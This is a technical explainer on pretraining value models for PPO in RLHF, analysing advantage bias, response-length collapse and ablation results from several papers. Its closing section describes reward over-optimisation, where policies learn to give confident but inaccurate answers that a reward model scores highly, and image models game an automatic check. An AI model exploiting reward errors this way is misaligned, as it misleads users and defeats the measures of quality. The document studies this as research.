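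This is why a value model must not be given the final outcome of the response it is evaluating. Venkatraman and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a baseline to leave the average policy update unchanged: given the text so far, any extra information the baseline uses is independent of the token being evaluated. A reference answer chosen before the response began satisfies this condition, but the response's final score does not, because the token may have helped determine it.

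Small violations may do little harm. If training on a batch moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards that response's return, every advantage shrinks by a tenth but keeps its sign and relative size. Using the average score of several responses to the same prompt as a baseline has a similar effect when the average includes the response being judged. With eight responses, Venkatraman and colleagues' formula gives advantages 7/8 as large as they would be if the baseline used only the other seven. The harm is greater when a value model memorises some returns much better than others, because this shrinks some advantages much more than others.

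Wu and colleagues accept some of this risk by training the value model on each batch before computing the advantages. Without that step, their average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, and from 60.8% to 58.8% on logic puzzles. In their set-up, the benefit of an up-to-date value model seems to have outweighed the loss of whatever signal it absorbed from the batch. Their single training pass per batch and value clipping both limit memorisation.

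Normalising the advantages can hide the problem. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean advantage and divide by the standard deviation. If a value model has memorised nearly all the returns in a batch, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining prediction errors to the usual size of an advantage. The policy updates are then normal in size but based mostly on noise.

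Memorisation during pretraining has a different effect, because PPO samples new responses for its policy updates. The advantages for those responses become unreliable rather than zero, as in the example where the value model's loss on fresh responses was 2.

### Reading the loss curve

Yuan and colleagues' loss curve falls steeply during "range alignment" and slowly during "knowledge injection", as one would expect if the loss has a floor above zero.

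The decomposition explains why the early drop is so fast. If the initial predictions are nearly all too high, or nearly all too low, then nearly every example pushes the weights in the same direction, and one shift of the output corrects most of the errors. Once the predictions have the right average, the remaining errors have different signs and their updates partly cancel. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn features that separate good prefixes from bad ones.

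The loss at the end of the first stage should equal the variance of the returns, because that is the loss of the best constant prediction. If the policy solves 30% of its training problems, for example, that constant is −0.4 and its loss is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, with an explained variance of 0. Any further drop in loss on fresh responses reflects real predictive skill. Yuan and colleagues say to wait for a "sufficiently low" explained variance. A trainer who followed that instruction literally could stop at the end of the first stage, with a value model that had learned only the average score.

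Explained variance can rise in the second stage even if the value model does not learn which tokens make success more likely. Suppose the policy solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A value model that recognises the easy problems but ignores everything the policy writes predicts 0.8 throughout responses to easy problems and −0.8 throughout the rest. Its loss is 0.36 and its explained variance is 0.64. To test whether a value model has learned which tokens matter, a trainer would have to measure how well it separates good from bad responses to the same prompt, preferably at several positions.

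A value model can fit the reward model's scores very closely even when those scores are poor measures of quality, because it is trained to predict them, errors included. In a plain PPO run with a learned reward model, Zheng and colleagues saw the training losses converge smoothly and the rewards rise, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy had found patterns that earned high scores without improving its answers.

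In practice, a value loss that "approaches zero" should mean that the loss has stopped falling on fresh responses from the frozen policy and that explained variance on observed returns has stopped rising. Where each levels off depends on the policy, the prompts and the scorer, so neither has a universal target.

A trainer can estimate how far the plateau is from the floor with the sampling method from Wu and colleagues' diagnostic test. They took 128 problems, cut one response to each at 20%, 50% and 80% of its length, and had the frozen policy write eight new continuations from each cut. The spread of the eight outcomes estimates the variance at that prefix, and their mean estimates its true value. Both estimates need a correction because there are so few continuations. On average, the mean squared deviation from the sample mean is only 7/8 of the true variance, and the squared distance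 between the prediction and the sample mean is too large by an eighth of that variance. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.18, which is too imprecise to judge any single prefix. Averaging over hundreds of prefixes can show how much of the remaining loss is the value model's own error.

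## Why can an unfitted value model damage the policy?

PPO scales each token's update by its advantage, which is calculated partly from the value model's predictions, so errors in those predictions affect the policy. The errors can add variance, which makes single updates noisier but leaves their average correct, or bias, which makes the average wrong. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015), which proposed GAE, treats bias as the more serious problem. Extra samples average out noise, but a biased update can lead to a poor policy however many samples the trainer collects. Whether a bad value model causes bias or only noise depends mainly on GAE's λ parameter.

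### Subtracting a wrong prediction adds noise

The policy gradient is the average of Â_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which the weights must move to make the chosen token more likely. At λ = 1, the advantage is the observed return minus the prediction, G_t − V(s_t). Let b(s) be any function of the prefix, such as a wildly wrong prediction. Its average contribution to the gradient is

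E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0.

The function b(s) comes out of the sum over next tokens because it is the same for every token. Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, the remaining sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy's weights are. At λ = 1, the expected update is therefore the same whether the value model is perfect, random or stuck at zero. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that depends only on what came before the token.

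Venkatraman and colleagues also conclude that, for language models, an imperfect value model leaves the gradient unbiased at λ = 1 but can make it noisier. An invented example shows the size of this effect. A policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability. A single weight sets the odds, and raising it makes A more likely. Responses with A score 5.5 and responses with B score 4.5. In the usual parametrisation, ∇ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

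| | Update if the prediction is 5 | Update if the prediction is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy samples A | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 |
| Policy samples B | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × 4.5 = −2.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2.5 |

When the value model predicts 5, the true value, every sample pushes the policy towards A by the same amount. When it predicts 0, both tokens have positive advantages, so PPO raises the probability of whichever one it sampled. The average update is still right, but it takes 100 responses to reduce its standard error to the size of the signal.

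Smaller batches often move the policy in the wrong direction. If a batch of ten contains four As and six Bs, the total update is 4 × 2.75 − 6 × 2.25 = −2.5, which makes the better token less likely. A batch of ten contains at least six Bs about 38% of the time.

### Errors in later predictions add bias

When λ is below 1, the advantage also contains the value model's predictions at later tokens. To see what their errors do, write e(s) for the prediction minus the true value at prefix s, with e = 0 once the response has ended. Without discounting, the expected GAE advantage after choosing token a_t is

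A(s_t, a_t) − e(s_t) + (1 − λ) Σ_{k≥1} λ^{k−1} E[ e(s_{t+k}) | s_t, a_t ].

The term −e(s_t) depends only on the prefix, so it cancels on average, as in the proof above. The last term is a weighted average of the errors at later prefixes, and a_t influences which prefixes those are. If a token tends to lead to text that the value model overestimates the value of, its advantage will be too high on average, however many samples are used.

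At λ = 1, the factor 1 − λ removes this term. At λ = 0, only the error at the next prefix remains. At λ = 0.95, the next 20 prefixes account for about 64% of the weight. Schulman and colleagues emphasise that a λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value model is inaccurate. In their robot experiments, the bias at λ = 0 was too large for good performance.

Yuan and colleagues appear to contradict this. They propose training the value model with λ = 1 and the policy with λ = 0.95, and argue that the mismatch is harmless because "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias". Their derivation rewrites the advantage as a mixture of multi-step returns minus V(s_t), then drops V(s_t). Dropping this baseline is correct, but every multi-step return that stops before the end of the response includes a final prediction, V(s_{t+l}), and these predictions remain in the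 last line of the derivation. An arbitrary value function can therefore still introduce bias through these bootstrapped terms.

A better argument for the recommended setting is that Monte Carlo targets should give more accurate predictions on long responses, because the final score reaches the early tokens at full strength. This accuracy matters because the bias in the policy update depends on how wrong the predictions are, not on which λ the trainer used to fit them. The claim about arbitrary value functions would also undermine the paper's explanation that ordinary PPO fails at λ = 0.95 because the value model is badly initialised.

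### How a copied reward model can shorten responses

When Yuan and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on competition mathematics, with the value model copied from a reward model, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell at the same time. Their verifier had no obvious bias toward short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that advantages were too high on average, especially for the earliest tokens.

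They trace this to the mismatch between the two models' tasks. A reward model tends to score earlier positions lower because the text there is less complete. When it is used as a value model, its predictions rise as the response grows, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each rise counts as a positive TD error, and GAE adds these errors together. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper on training reasoning models, repeats this explanation.

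A positive bias can shorten responses, but only if it favours stopping over continuing from the same prefix. If every possible next token received the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out.

Suppose every response earns a score of 1, regardless of length. The true value is then 1 everywhere, so no token is better than any other. But the value model's predictions climb steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 tokens. After 200 tokens, the prediction is 0.2. If the policy stops there, it receives the score immediately, and the advantage of the end marker is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it continues to 1,000 tokens, the prediction rises by only 0.001 per token, and the advantage of continuing depends on how many of those small rises GAE adds up.

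| λ | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.999888 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At λ = 0.95, PPO strongly reinforces stopping, although stopping brings no benefit. At λ = 1, both choices have an advantage of 0.8, so PPO favors neither. The value model's prediction is equally wrong at both values of λ, but at λ = 1 the error affects both choices equally and cancels on average.

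The linear rise in predictions doesn't reproduce everything Yuan and colleagues reported. At λ = 0.95, an advantage mostly reflects how much the prediction changes over the next few dozen tokens, so continuing has an advantage of about 0.02 at nearly every position. They observed the greatest bias at the start, which would require the predictions to rise fastest there.

In mathematics, stopping early usually means a wrong answer, which the verifier scores −1. Whether that score deters stopping early depends on the scale of the value model's predictions. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a value model copied from it might predict −3 at an early prefix, below any score the verifier can give. Stopping there with a wrong answer would then have an advantage of −1 − (−3) = 2. If the predictions rose slowly, continuing would have an advantage near zero at λ = 0.95, so PPO would reinforce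 stopping early.

Responses can become longer rather than shorter. Zheng and colleagues also copied the reward model into the value model, but they trained on dialogue with a learned reward model, and the policy's responses grew longer when ordinary PPO broke down. Their reward model sometimes gave higher scores to longer but less accurate responses. Such rewards may outweigh any pressure from the value model towards shorter responses. The evidence for length collapse comes from long reasoning with a verifier, so it may not apply to ordinary RLHF.

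Setting λ to 1 for the policy removes the bias that comes from the value model, but it brings back the full variance of the observed returns. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on a set of reasoning puzzles and got clearly higher rewards with the lower value. They chose the lower value so that about 40% of the final score's weight would still reach the first token of an 8,192-token response. In the illustration above, this setting leaves a gap of only about 0.03 between stopping and continuing. A small bias can be worth accepting to reduce noise, provided that λ suits the length of the responses.

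### Predictions at the wrong overall level

A freshly initialised value model may simply predict values near 0 for every token. If scores average 5, as in the example with tokens A and B, nearly every sampled token then has a positive advantage, and PPO pushes their probabilities up. Since probabilities must add up to 1, tokens that the policy didn't sample become less likely. At λ = 1, this is the noise described earlier, and it averages out over many batches.

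When λ is below 1, value predictions that are all too low or too high by the same amount also bias the policy's response length. If the score is 5 and every prediction is 0, the end marker has an advantage of 5, but a token n steps before it has an advantage of only 5λⁿ, which is about 0.03 at λ = 0.95 and n = 100. The policy therefore favors stopping now over writing another 100 tokens, even though the predictions are flat. If the predictions are instead too high by 5, stopping has an advantage of −5 and continuing has one of about −0.03, so the policy learns to delay ending the response.

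Even at λ = 1, the cancellation depends on how the trainer averages the loss. Lambert describes a variant, found in some PPO implementations, that averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token then has a weight of 1/T, where T is the response's length. The proof fails here because T depends on which tokens the policy chooses. If every prediction is too high by c, the error adds

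−c ∇E[ 1/T ]

to the expected update. With predictions that are 5 too low, c = −5, and the policy moves towards a higher average 1/T, which means shorter responses whether or not they are correct. Dividing by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum length, restores the cancellation.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to λ = 1, arguing that it may favour shorter responses regardless of correctness and that it amplifies noise in proportion to length. The analysis assumes a loss averaged over each response's length, a case the proof doesn't cover, so the two results can both be right. In the paper's PPO experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the policy loss fell as responses grew longer. This correlation fits the idea that the loss drives length, but it can't isolate the effect of λ or of the value model.

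The proof also assumes that the policy generating the tokens is the same as the policy being updated. Many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical. The copy that generates text may also be a few updates old. Lambert shows that the average advantage then no longer cancels and becomes a drift term that affects the weights regardless of which tokens were good.

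In the example with tokens A and B, suppose the generating copy gives A a probability of 0.45 while the training copy gives it 0.5. The expected update is still 0.25 if the value model predicts 5, but if it predicts 0, the expected update is 0.45 × 2.75 − 0.55 × 2.25 = 0, and the signal disappears. Gaps between the two copies are often much smaller, but they can compound over thousands of tokens. A value model whose predictions are at the right level keeps the average advantage near zero, which limits the drift.

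### What normalisation and clipping can repair

At λ = 1, normalising the advantages largely corrects an error that shifts every value prediction by the same amount, because it subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each one. In the unlucky batch of four As and six Bs, the mean advantage is 4.9 when the prediction is 0. Subtracting it leaves 0.6 for each A and −0.4 for each B, and the total update becomes 2.4 in favour of A instead of 2.5 against it.

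Subtracting one mean doesn't help if the error differs between prompts. Suppose responses to an easy prompt have an average reward of 8, responses to a hard prompt average 2, and the value model always predicts 0. After subtracting the overall mean of 5, PPO makes nearly every token in the easy prompt's responses more likely and nearly every token in the hard prompt's responses less likely. A fitted value model would predict 8 for the first prompt and 2 for the second, so each response would be judged relative to others for the same prompt.

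Normalisation also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady. But if prediction errors make the standard deviation five times larger, the division shrinks the useful part of each advantage to a fifth. The noise then slows learning instead of causing overly large updates.

Normalising the advantages can make bias worse. If nine of ten responses in the stopping illustration at λ = 0.95 run to 1,000 tokens and one stops at 200, almost all the advantages are close to 0.02, so their standard deviation is only about 0.026. After normalisation, the early end marker has an advantage of about 30, while the advantage of continuing is close to zero.

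Limiting the size of advantages would reduce that 30 but keep its sign. Zheng and colleagues found that a strict limit on advantages stabilised their dialogue training about as well as a limit on rewards did, at least for a while, but they recommend limiting the rewards. Normalising the rewards also brings their average close to zero, which is roughly where a new value head's predictions start. This reduces the initial error in the overall level of its predictions, but doesn't fix predictions that rise with position.

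PPO's clipping limits the change in a token's probability. But as Lambert points out, the ratio between new and old probabilities is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on each batch, so that step is never clipped. Trainers commonly take one to four steps per batch, and clipping has no effect if they take only one.

Clipping roughly limits how far several steps on one batch can move the policy, but the next batch starts from the updated policy. Suppose the policy has a 0.001 chance of stopping at every token, so its responses average 1,000 tokens. If a biased advantage raises that chance by 20% in each batch, it reaches about 0.011 after 13 batches, and the average length falls to about 93 tokens. Clipping slows the collapse but can't prevent it, because the steps it allows are still in the wrong direction.

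The KL penalty also discourages such changes, though perhaps not strongly enough. With β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, a tenfold rise in the chance of stopping reduces the end marker's reward by 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, compared with the false advantage of 0.8 in the illustration. Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, so their runs had no such penalty.

### What the early updates can destroy

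An unfitted value model may do lasting damage to the policy, even though the value model itself usually improves after training on some returns. Yuan and colleagues explain that in traditional reinforcement learning, the policy and the value model both start from random weights, so the policy has little to lose from early mistakes. A language model, however, starts PPO with abilities it learned in supervised training. The researchers had used dozens of examples to teach their model to reason at length before answering, and they say that a misaligned value model can easily disrupt this pattern. When they pretrained the value model, response length no longer collapsed.

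They add that fitting the value model matters more as the starting policy gets stronger. This is plausible, since a stronger policy's performance can drop further. But they present it as an impression from their experiments and don't report runs that vary only the strength of the starting policy.

Length collapse is also hard to undo, because PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates. Once the policy has almost stopped producing long chains of reasoning, few are left to train either the policy or the value model. The value model may be accurate for short responses by then, but accurate advantages can't reinforce long responses that the policy no longer samples.

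Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for value pretraining, based on dialogue training with a learned reward model. They interpret fluctuations in the training curves early in PPO as a sign that training is mostly fitting the value model, while the policy has no consistent direction. Each change in the value model changes which tokens have positive advantages, so successive policy updates may partly undo one another. They call this explanation intuitive and don't measure whether the updates conflict.

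It explains why they prefer value pretraining to learning-rate warm-up. In their set-up, warm-up applied to both models for the first 10% of steps. It kept the policy from moving far on bad advantages, but it also slowed the value model when its predictions most needed to improve. Value pretraining lets the value model learn at full speed while the policy stays fixed.

Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that early noise can have lasting effects even without bias. In their main experiments, they used λ = 1 and pretrained their value models for only 20 steps. On Sudoku, the policy trained with an ordinary value model did worse than one trained with the average score of several responses as its baseline. Yet when they combined the two baselines using weights fitted to the data, the value model received more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, so it could evidently learn to predict the returns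 well.

They hypothesize that relying entirely on a poorly fitted value model slowed the policy's early learning, and that this delay compounded. Training recovered much of the lost performance when the baseline started as the average score and shifted towards the value model as that model improved. This result fits the hypothesis, but the combined baseline may also have helped later in training by reducing the effect of the value model's remaining errors.

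## What do experiments show when the step is left out?

The effect of leaving out value pretraining before PPO varies across experiments. In an early test on dialogue, leaving it out made the start of training less steady but hardly changed the outcome. In two later tests on competition mathematics, policies trained without it ended up solving few problems. The effects in tests on image generation and simulated robots fell between these extremes.

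### Dialogue with a learned reward model

Zheng and colleagues ran the dialogue test with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The prompts came from a set of 28,000 queries about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a learned reward model scored the responses. Zheng and colleagues compared three starting points for the value model: a copy of the reward model, the supervised model with a randomly initialized value head, and a value model pretrained on the frozen policy.

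Pretraining the value model made early training more stable. Runs that initialized the value model from the reward model and from the supervised model converged to similar results, and the researchers concluded that initialization mattered mainly for numerical stability early on. It mattered much less than supervised fine-tuning of the policy, since a policy that skipped fine-tuning in the same experiments lost much of its language ability.

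The researchers show these results as training curves without final scores, so they don't quantify the effect. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the finished PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time. But the judges did not compare policies from the three starting points with one another, so a difference in quality could have gone unnoticed.

All three runs used the rest of PPO-max, which includes a KL penalty, normalised and clipped rewards, and a clipped value loss. The experiment therefore measures what pretraining adds to a recipe that already has several other safeguards. The researchers recommend value pretraining as a replacement for learning-rate warm-up, but their general set-up includes warm-up. If all three runs followed that set-up, they cannot show whether pretraining is a good replacement.

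A critic that has not been pretrained may be only one cause of the unsteady start. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report early fluctuations at every KL weight they tried. The fluctuations disappeared only when they changed the importance sampling, PPO's correction for the difference between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being updated.

### Competition mathematics with a verifier

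The effect was far larger when Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, with context limited to 8,000 tokens in these comparisons. After ordinary PPO, with a copy of the reward model as the value model, the policy answered 5.6% of the problems correctly. Adding value pretraining raised this to 29.4%, and the full VC-PPO method reached 41.9%. The full method also uses "decoupled GAE", which sets λ to 1 for the value model's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages.

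The text describes removing either component from the full method, but the results include no run that removes only value pretraining. The 29.4% run lacks decoupled GAE, so it presumably used the same λ for the policy and the value model. If that λ was 0.95, as in the ordinary PPO run, the two runs differ only in pretraining. But a second set of results, with varying policy λ, suggests that the 29.4% run used a λ of 1.

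| Run | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO, full method | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

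GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces consists of programming problems. The second and third rows match in three of four columns. The match for 32 attempts could easily be chance, because those scores are all multiples of 1/30 and can take few values. The exact matches on single AIME attempts and on GPQA are less likely to be chance. The full method's row is also nearly identical to the row for λ = 0.99, although the standard setting in the set-up is 0.95.

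If the 29.4% run used λ = 1 throughout, it differs from ordinary PPO in λ as well as in pretraining. At λ = 1, errors in the value model no longer bias the policy update, so a run without pretraining might also have avoided the collapse. Some of the 23.8-point gain could then come from the change in λ.

Open-Reasoner-Zero gives some support to this possibility. According to *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for multimodal reasoning models, the project used "vanilla" PPO with λ = 1, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty, and both response length and benchmark scores rose. The word "vanilla" suggests, but doesn't establish, that the value model had no pretraining.

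A fairer comparison within Yuan and colleagues' results keeps the policy's λ at 0.95. At that setting, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.3%. The 35.7-point difference is the joint effect of pretraining the value model and giving it Monte Carlo targets during PPO. It is too large to be explained by a small test set, but this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers also ran GRPO, which has no value model and compares each response with others to the same prompt. It scored 35.8% with the same context limit, so pretraining alone, or pretraining with λ = 1, did worse than using no value model.

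### Removing only the pretraining

*VAPO* reports the missing run. Its method makes seven changes to PPO, including value pretraining and decoupled GAE, and the ByteDance researchers removed them one at a time. They again used Qwen2.5-32B and a verifier. Each score below is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME problems.

| Change removed | What the change does | Score |
|---|---|---|
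| None (full VAPO) | | 60 |
| Value pretraining | Trains the value model for 50 steps before the policy | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | Uses λ = 1 for value targets and a separate λ for the policy | 33 |
| Length-adaptive GAE | Raises the policy's λ for longer responses | 45 |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token in a batch the same weight | 53 |
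| Positive-example loss | Adds imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 responses for each of 512 prompts, instead of one for each of 8,192 | 55 |
| All seven (ordinary PPO) | | 5 |

Without value pretraining, the policy collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO, even though the other six changes were in place. This experiment isolates the step much better than the earlier paper does. The value model still trained on Monte Carlo targets during PPO, but it didn't recover soon enough to prevent the collapse.

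The run also shows that raising λ for longer responses does not replace pretraining. *VAPO* sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × l), where l is the response length, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. The advantage at any token then reflects changes in the value model's predictions over roughly the next twentieth of the response. As in the earlier illustration, suppose that predictions rise steadily from 0 to 1 along a response although every response earns 1. Stopping a fifth of the way through then has an advantage of 0.8, compared with about 0.05 for continuing, whatever the response length, so the bias towards stopping is nearly as strong as at λ = 0.95.

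Yuan and colleagues had argued that a bad value model disrupts the reasoning pattern a policy learns from supervised examples. *VAPO* used no supervised fine-tuning data, so its policy had not learned such a pattern, but ordinary PPO still produced a model that answered without reasoning. Skipping value pretraining can apparently destroy reasoning habits that the policy acquired in general pretraining, or prevent it from developing longer reasoning.

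The 49-point drop isn't pretraining's share of the total improvement, because the seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that separate VAPO from ordinary PPO. The changes depend on one another, so removing one can also undo the benefit of several others. Adding value pretraining alone to ordinary PPO might therefore gain much less than 49 points, but *VAPO* doesn't test this.

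Random variation is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The researchers repeated the full recipe three times and got peak scores of 60 to 61 each time, although they report no repeats for the runs with one of the changes removed. A more serious limit is that the value model always started as a copy of a reward model. The collapse may be less severe when it starts as a supervised model with a new value head, but *VAPO* didn't test that setup. The two mathematics papers also share several authors, a base model and a company, so the second doesn't independently replicate the first.

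### Image generation and simulated robots

A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as an action, much as RLHF treats each token. Their value model predicts the reward for the finished image from the prompt, the step number and the diffusion model's internal representation of the partly denoised image.

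Researchers tested value pretraining on GenEval, which automatically checks whether an image contains the objects specified in the prompt, in the right numbers and colours. The reward is 1 if the image passes every check and 0 otherwise. They initialised the value model as a copy of the diffusion model with new output layers, then pretrained it on Monte Carlo returns.

| Value pretraining | GenEval score |
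|---|---|
| None | 0.5419 |
| 15 iterations | 0.6392 |
| 50 iterations | 0.6138 |
| 100 iterations | 0.5932 |

The 15-iteration score is the same as the paper's main result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the test probably used that model, which scored 0.1558 before reinforcement learning. If so, the run without pretraining still achieved about 80% of the best run's improvement, but it scored lower than GRPO, which reached 0.5888 on the same model, while all three runs with pretraining scored higher than GRPO.

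The mechanism behind length collapse can't explain the gap in this experiment. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 50 denoising steps for every image, so the policy could not learn to stop early. Liang and colleagues also set λ to 1, which removes the bias from later predictions. The most likely cause is noise from wrong baselines, which normalising the advantages over a whole batch doesn't fully correct. All runs lasted 300 iterations, so the results can't show whether the critic that wasn't pretrained would have caught up with more training.

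The paper states that pretraining the value model helps especially with pass-or-fail rewards, but it compares runs with and without pretraining only on GenEval. It doesn't include the same comparison for a reward model trained on human preferences, which would have been closer to RLHF.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) measured training speed instead of final performance. Its 15 simulated control tasks, in which robots walk or an arm moves objects, use programmed rewards rather than human preferences. The policy first learned to imitate an expert that had reached 65% of the target return. The researchers then ran this policy, pretrained the value model on its returns, and counted the simulation steps needed for PPO to reach the target, including those used for demonstrations and pretraining.

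Pretraining both networks took 30.9% fewer steps on average than pretraining only the policy. The paper's headline saving of 86.1% is relative to pretraining neither network, so most of it comes from imitating the expert. On Walker2D, a walking task, value pretraining cut the total from about 191,000 steps to 56,000. When only the policy was pretrained, performance on this task fell below the expert's early in PPO, as one would expect if an untrained value network were damaging a good policy.

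In three tasks, the total number of steps rose by 1.9% to 9.2%. PPO took as many steps as it did without pretraining, and the increase came from collecting returns for the value model. Two of the three tasks involve a simulated humanoid, whose states have many more dimensions than those of the other robots. That could make the value model harder to fit, but the researchers say the reason remains unclear.

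The average saving may overstate what value pretraining contributes. The full method also uses a special policy network, part of which stays frozen during PPO, and this network reduced the number of steps by 22.1% in a separate test. If the runs without value pretraining used an ordinary policy network, value pretraining might save only about 11% of steps. The evidence that it helps at all looks stronger. When Kernbach and colleagues varied the amount of data for value pretraining within their own method, using some data worked better than using none in 12 of the 15 tasks.

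They also tested an earlier method that freezes the policy during the first part of PPO and trains only the value model, like the critic-only steps in verl and OpenRLHF. By their figures, this reduced the number of later PPO steps in 14 tasks. But it beat policy-only pretraining in only seven when the frozen steps were counted, because there were often many of them. On the Humanoid task, for example, it saved about 10,000 steps of joint training but required 46,000 steps with the policy frozen.

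### Why the size of the effect differs

In the four studies with a single score at the end, the effect doesn't simply follow λ.

| Study | Source of reward | Policy's λ | Length | Effect of leaving pretraining out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Learned reward model | 0.9 | Dialogue response | Less steady start, similar convergence |
| Yuan and colleagues | Verifier | 0.95 | Up to 8,000 tokens of context | 5.6% instead of 41.3%, with bootstrapped value targets as well |
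| *VAPO* | Verifier | Rises with length | Long reasoning | 11 instead of 60 |
| Liang and colleagues | Automatic pass-or-fail check | 1 | 50 denoising steps | 0.54 instead of 0.64 |

The dialogue study used the lowest λ, so its policy relied most heavily on the value model's later predictions. At λ = 0.9, the final score has almost no weight in the first token's advantage, even in a 200-token response. A value model that wasn't pretrained should therefore have caused at least as much bias in the dialogue study as in the mathematics runs, so something else must have limited its effect.

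The difference in results may be due to the task. A dialogue answer can lose a few sentences and still be good, but a policy that stops reasoning before it answers will get most AIME problems wrong. The dialogue reward model's bias towards long responses may also have offset any pressure to stop early.

The copied reward model was probably also a better starting point in dialogue than in mathematics. In dialogue, the original reward model scored the responses, so the copy already predicted the right score at the last token, apart from the normalisation of rewards. In mathematics, a verifier gave the score, so the copy could be wrong even at the last token. This can't be the whole explanation, because the dialogue run that started from a random value head also converged to similar results.

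Zheng and colleagues also updated the policy more slowly, using half the learning rate of the two mathematics papers. Their value model's learning rate was 3.3 times the policy's, compared with twice in the mathematics papers. The value model could therefore improve more before the policy had changed much, and the KL penalty further limited the policy's changes. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

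### Over-optimising the reward

Value pretraining doesn't make the reward more reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that rewards rose in their ordinary PPO run, but the answers did not improve to match. They call this "pattern collapse" and attribute it to over-optimisation of the policy against the reward model, not to a badly fitted value model.

One of their examples shows the kind of error a policy can exploit. When a user asked for a recipe for an Iraqi dish, annotators preferred an answer that asked for more information, but the reward model preferred one that described the dish inaccurately and sounded confident. Suppose the reward model gives the request for more information a score of 1 and the inaccurate answer a score of 2, and the policy gives each answer half the time. A perfect value model predicts 1.5 at the prompt, so the inaccurate answer has an advantage of 0.5 and the request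 for more information has −0.5. PPO then makes the inaccurate answer more likely.

A value model that has not been pretrained and predicts 0 would give the answers advantages of 2 and 1. At λ = 1, the average update would still favour the inaccurate answer as much as with a fitted value model, but with more noise. Fitting the value model removes this extra noise, so the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistake sooner.

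The KL penalty addresses this problem more directly by limiting how far the policy can drift to get a high score. Zheng and colleagues found it critical for stability at a weight of 0.05, whereas they report that earlier work at Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and saw no significant effect. In their own tests, lower weights let the reward climb higher and the policy drift further. Of the constraints they tried, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output, kept training stable over long runs. They recommend the KL penalty because changing one setting of the entropy bonus by 10% made training fail.

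Liang and colleagues are less optimistic about the KL penalty. Even with a pretrained value model, their image models exploited GenEval early in training by drawing the requested objects and leaving out the background. A KL penalty slowed this down, but once runs with and without the penalty had reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. This is compatible with the finding of Zheng and colleagues, who compared training curves over the same number of steps, whereas Liang and colleagues compared models at the same reward. A KL penalty can prevent these problems for the length of a training run, but it doesn't make a high reward a more reliable sign of quality.

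The image results also complicate the case for dropping the penalty when a verifier provides the reward. Yuan and colleagues set its weight to zero, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule-based reward the way it exploits a learned one. That is reasonable when only a correct final answer matters. GenEval is also rule-based, but it leaves out much of what people want from a picture, and Liang and colleagues found that models usually exploited such checks more severely than learned preference scores.

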